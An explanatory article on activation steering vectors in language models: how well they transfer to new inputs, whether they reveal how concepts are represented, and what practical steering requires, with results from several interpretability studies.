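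They also tested DoLa, which favours factual answers by comparing the model's predictions at an early layer with those at the last, without adding a vector. On one version of TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family DoLa's inventors had reported results on. It made no difference in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral or OLMo, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

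This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because a correlation in steerability between models only means that the same behaviours are relatively easy to steer in each of them. Tan and colleagues also added mean differences to chat models' activations to shift their answers, while function and task vectors have to make a model perform a task it hasn't seen in the prompt.

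### What a model reports and what it does

Many of the questions in the multiple-choice datasets ask a model to describe itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors that change such descriptions also change behaviour. They built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and added them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steered with the same vectors, the models either filled in two questionnaires or played two games. In one game the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to inflate a balloon. In both, going further increases the reward but risks a loss.

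The researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side. The table gives the median effects.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour in the games | Answers to the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
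| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors from personality profiles and descriptions changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but changed behaviour in none. Stronger steering didn't change behaviour either. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but barely changed self-reports. These vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they don't represent a general willingness to take risks.

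Only the vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both. Kocielnik and colleagues then removed the parts of these vectors that lay along twelve directions for wording, mostly cues about choosing large quantities. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices. Much of the apparent effect on risk-taking was therefore probably an effect on numbers.

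The directions that changed self-reports were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour, so the researchers could combine them. Adding one of each shifted self-reports and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction shifted them opposite ways in 77% of cases, for instance making a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks.

The study covers one trait and two games, and it measures the models' choices by answer-token probabilities, so it doesn't show that self-report and behaviour are always separate. But it suggests another reason why vectors built from multiple-choice questions might fail in Hao and colleagues' test. A vector could change what a model says when asked about a trait without making the trait appear in anything else it writes.

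### A protocol for testing transfer

These experiments suggest a better way to test a steering vector on unfamiliar inputs:

1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the layer, tokens and strength on familiar validation questions, and keep them for every later test. Tuning them again on the new inputs would partly adapt the method to those inputs.
2. **Change one thing at a time.** Test familiar questions with multiple-choice answers, familiar questions with free-text answers, new questions with multiple-choice answers, and new questions with free-text answers. Hao and colleagues ran only the first and last of these. For negation in CLIP, the equivalent would be to change the negation cue, the subject of the captions and the style of the images separately.
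3. **Measure individual inputs.** Steer each one at several strengths in both directions, with the answers in both orders, and report the share with a negative slope as well as the average. With 500 inputs, this share has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 30, the margin is about 18.
4. **Build a second vector from the new inputs.** If it works and the old one doesn't, the problem is transfer. If neither works, the behaviour may not be steerable in that setting with this method.
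5. **Compare with simpler interventions.** Use random directions and vectors from shuffled labels, all with the same length as the real vector, and a written instruction.
6. **Include a task in which the model has to act.** Check that the vector doesn't succeed through a side effect, such as a preference for large numbers.
7. **Measure damage separately.** Record general ability and coherence at the strength used in the other tests, and don't multiply them into the score for the behaviour.

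## What successful steering shows about how concepts are represented

If adding a vector makes a model write more positive film reviews, the model may represent sentiment along that vector, or the vector may affect the reviews in some other way. Both kinds of vector can be useful, but only the first would show how the model represents sentiment.

### Why the directions might be the model's own

The best argument that models represent concepts as directions is that simple methods often work. Linear probes can predict truth, sentiment and many other properties from activations they were not trained on, and adding vectors for such concepts often changes the output as intended. Successful steering with the mean difference is particularly good evidence because that vector is calculated without using the model's output. If later layers did not use the direction along which activations for kind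 and hostile reviews differ, adding it should have no more effect than adding a random vector.

Each neuron in an MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that later layers respond to added vectors in at least partly predictable ways.

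The architecture doesn't guarantee that steering will work. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every activation is a sum of earlier layers' outputs, but that this is trivially true even of a network without a residual stream, where the last layer has a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The note suggests that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to additions, which would explain why steering often works.

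### Small pushes look linear in any smooth network

Let m(h) be a score for a behaviour when the activation is h, and let w be a direction. For a small enough strength s,

m(h + sw) ≈ m(h) + s(g·w)

where g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of m at h. This is true of any smooth function, however the model represents the behaviour. Suppose that the score is simply the square of the activation's reading along w.

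| Reading before the push | Score, no push | Score, push of 0.1 | Score, push of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Within each row the effect of steering looks linear, because the score changes in nearly equal steps, but the same push raises the score in one row and lowers it in the other. A score that was linear everywhere would have the same gradient at every activation. The anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found show that the gradient often differs between activations.

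Success on the training prompts is also weak evidence, for much the same reason that a probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. If the prompts' gradients are linearly independent, a vector with 4,096 entries can raise the score on up to 4,096 prompts at once without representing anything in particular. Success on new prompts, at strengths too large for the linear approximation to hold, is stronger evidence because calculus doesn't guarantee it. Many steering vectors achieve this for some behaviours.

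### Different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose activations have two entries and later layers use only their sum. Adding (1, 0) raises the sum by 1. So does adding (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), or (−1, 2), which points partly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.45. Later layers ignore (1, −1) and its multiples (the null space), so adding any of them to a steering vector makes no difference. If we measure only the output, we can't tell which of these steering vectors the model normally uses.

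Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that the same problem arises in language models whenever at least one direction has no effect in the linear approximation of the later layers. But the approximation can change from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have one for another.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one, then had classifiers score the steered text for the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the average score changed by only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their scores differed by less than 0.27 standard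 deviations. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because two vectors that hardly affected a trait would also get similar scores.

The vectors were equivalent only for the trait being scored. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the model's next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more, a result they stress. Geometry alone predicts this, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one. If all directions matter equally, adding should change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacing, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

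They also estimated that activations vary along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They used 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 199 dimensions in any model, and directions along which activations vary little may still affect later layers. These limits don't change the main conclusion that a change in sentiment scores can't identify one vector as the model's representation of sentiment. The vectors that Braun and colleagues built from different prompt types also support this conclusion, since some were nearly perpendicular but worked about equally well on average.

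Knowing which directions ordinary activations vary along narrows the choice of vector. If positive and negative examples in the two-entry model differ only in the first entry, only (1, 0) of the three vectors matches that difference. A vector that steers and also matches the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples is therefore better evidence of how the model represents a concept than a vector that only steers, though it can still contain confounds.

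### Vectors that steer but don't translate into words

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that models store concepts as vectors that are added together, and that a linear decoder can recover them. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether steering depends on linear decoding, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

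The twelve tasks were:

- giving antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms (the category something belongs to)
- naming capitals and the colours of objects, and translating English into Spanish
- forming past tenses and plurals
- capitalising a word, giving its first letter and reversing it
- reversing the sentiment of a text

Each of Nadaf's function vectors is the mean difference between activations on prompts with and without worked examples. This is simpler than the method described earlier, which adds up the outputs of selected attention heads. Nadaf looked for the answer inside the unsteered model using the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation into scores for tokens by applying the model's final normalisation and final matrix. A task counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the right token was among the ten highest-scoring for more than 10% of examples, and as steerable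 if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy.

Of 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, ten were only steerable, three were only decodable, and one was neither. In the base version of Llama, a vector for naming capitals reached 88% accuracy, but the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of countries.

The vectors also transferred well between prompt templates. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", giving 56 ordered pairs of different templates. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the nine tasks that base Llama could be steered to do.

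| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Synonyms | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| Capitals | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| English to Spanish | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Object colours | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Past tense | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| Plurals | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Capitalising | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| First letter | 35.7 | 34.0 |

These figures use the best layer and strength, so they are somewhat optimistic. The cosine between the vectors from two templates barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variation once Nadaf accounted for the task.

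The gap between steering and the lens comes partly from scoring. Steered text counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, so a model that merely repeated the word would pass the first-letter task. The lens was correct only if it showed the answer's first token. Even after steering, the lens showed the right capital in base Llama at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual next-token prediction, so unless Nadaf left that layer out, the model must usually have written something else before the capital.

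The same vector produces "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so regardless of the scoring, it can't contain the answer. It acts more like an instruction, and later layers look up the capital. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors themselves, the top words were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to any example.

A stronger decoder, a small neural network trained on the activations, could find the answers in five of the ten cases that were only steerable. Nadaf compared it with a control network trained on shuffled labels. For object colours, the decoder had the right answer in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but so did the control, because there are few common colours to guess from.

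A powerful decoder can also do part of the task itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already done that part. This is one reason to restrict decoders. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that most studies mapping a network onto a simpler algorithm allow only linear maps, although the definition of such a mapping doesn't require linearity.

### One direction for four tasks

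Hewitt's two experiments each challenge a different part of the linear representation hypothesis. In one, the direction v mentioned earlier steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three tasks. One of the tasks was to respond with negative sentiment. This result challenges the idea that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept.

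If concepts compose by addition, adding two steering vectors should combine their effects. Hewitt trained vectors v₁ and v₂ that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent on desired responses, as described earlier, and added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such a penalty discourages the vector from changing the model's predictions more than the task requires. In the first experiment, the same vector v had to work for four tasks, each at its own strength.

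A few artificial neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a common operation in neural networks. If x is the reading along v, define

A = r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

B = r(x − 3) − 2r(x − 4) + r(x − 5)

At x = 2, A is 1 and B is 0, and at x = 4 these values are swapped. If A triggers one task and B another, doubling the push switches tasks. For the second experiment, let x and y be the readings along v₁ and v₂, and let r(x − y), r(y − x) and r(x + y − 1) trigger three tasks. Adding v₁ alone then triggers only the first task, adding v₂ alone only the second, and adding both only the third. Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so gradient descent has many nonlinear responses to use.

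The results refute the general rule that if a vector steers towards a concept, its length measures the concept's intensity and adding it to another such vector combines the two concepts. As Hewitt acknowledges, they don't refute the claim that some directions behave this way. A model could have such a direction for sentiment and also write negative text when steered with v at one particular length.

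### Are trained vectors unnatural?

One could reply that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. They were optimized by gradient descent to have strange effects, and ordinary text may never produce activations like the steered ones. On this view, the experiments show how a model can be made to behave, while mean differences and sparse autoencoder features show how it normally works.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider vectors made by averaging activations more natural. An average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that there may be a formal definition of naturalness that excludes these counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to propose one.

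Steering better doesn't seem to show that a vector is the one the model uses, since many different vectors can have the same effect. A reasonable definition of the model's own vectors might require that ordinary activations vary along the direction and that the steered activations resemble ordinary ones. Another might require that a vector be a sum of a few neurons' output vectors. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so neurons' output vectors are plausible candidates for the ones a model uses. But nobody has shown that either definition excludes Hewitt's vectors, and a mean difference multiplied by a large strength could also fail the first definition.

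### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values.

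To test whether models use the circle of weekdays, researchers gave Mistral and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

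Engels and colleagues still call the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane from which a linear probe can read the day. But adding a fixed vector cannot move every day to the next, as a rotation by 51.4 degrees does. If Monday is at (1, 0), the step to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday, at 154 degrees, gives a point at 136 degrees, back towards Wednesday. The seven steps from each day to the next also add up to zero, so the mean difference for "one day later" is zero.

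The circle may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally long push off the circle, along a direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

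When researchers moved the activation steadily around the circle of weekdays at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output smoothly. A smooth response at such a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the model represents intermediate values. The points between days lie on a curve that the researchers fitted, and activations from ordinary web text didn't fill those gaps once the researchers had removed the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days.

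Some of these results support the linear representation hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, concepts combine by addition, which predicts the shift shared by all seven days. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one day and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew. This fits the rule that a concept's intensity corresponds to scaling, if intensity includes the model's confidence. So a concept can need two dimensions and have only seven meaningful positions, yet still approximately follow both rules.

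Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe a clearer exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence used a different order of magnitude, rather than a separate direction, to store the token at each position, somewhat as 37 stores a 3 in the tens place and a 7 in the ones place. This disproves the claim that neural networks represent everything linearly, though these networks differ greatly from current language models.

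### What practical steering requires

Hewitt distinguishes the claim that a direction behaves linearly in some contexts from the claim that linearity is reliable enough to base safety work on.

To be useful in practice, a steering vector only has to move the output the right way for one behaviour, in one model and at one layer. It has to do this on nearly all the relevant inputs, at the strengths in use, without too much damage. The effect doesn't have to be linear, as long as it keeps the right sign and is large enough. The vector also doesn't have to be unique or correspond to recognisable words.

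Even this limited claim fails for some behaviours, often those whose contrast pairs give conflicting directions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the behaviours they couldn't steer may have no linear representation, or that the model may represent each as several separate behaviours, though poor datasets could also explain the failures.

Other uses need stronger assumptions. Adding two vectors to get both effects assumes that concepts combine by addition, at least for that pair. Steering at strengths beyond those tested assumes that scaling the vector scales the intensity of the concept. Removing a direction to stop a model from using a concept works only if the model has no other representation of it. Weekdays, for example, are represented in a plane, so removing one direction would leave the other, which still separates most of the days.
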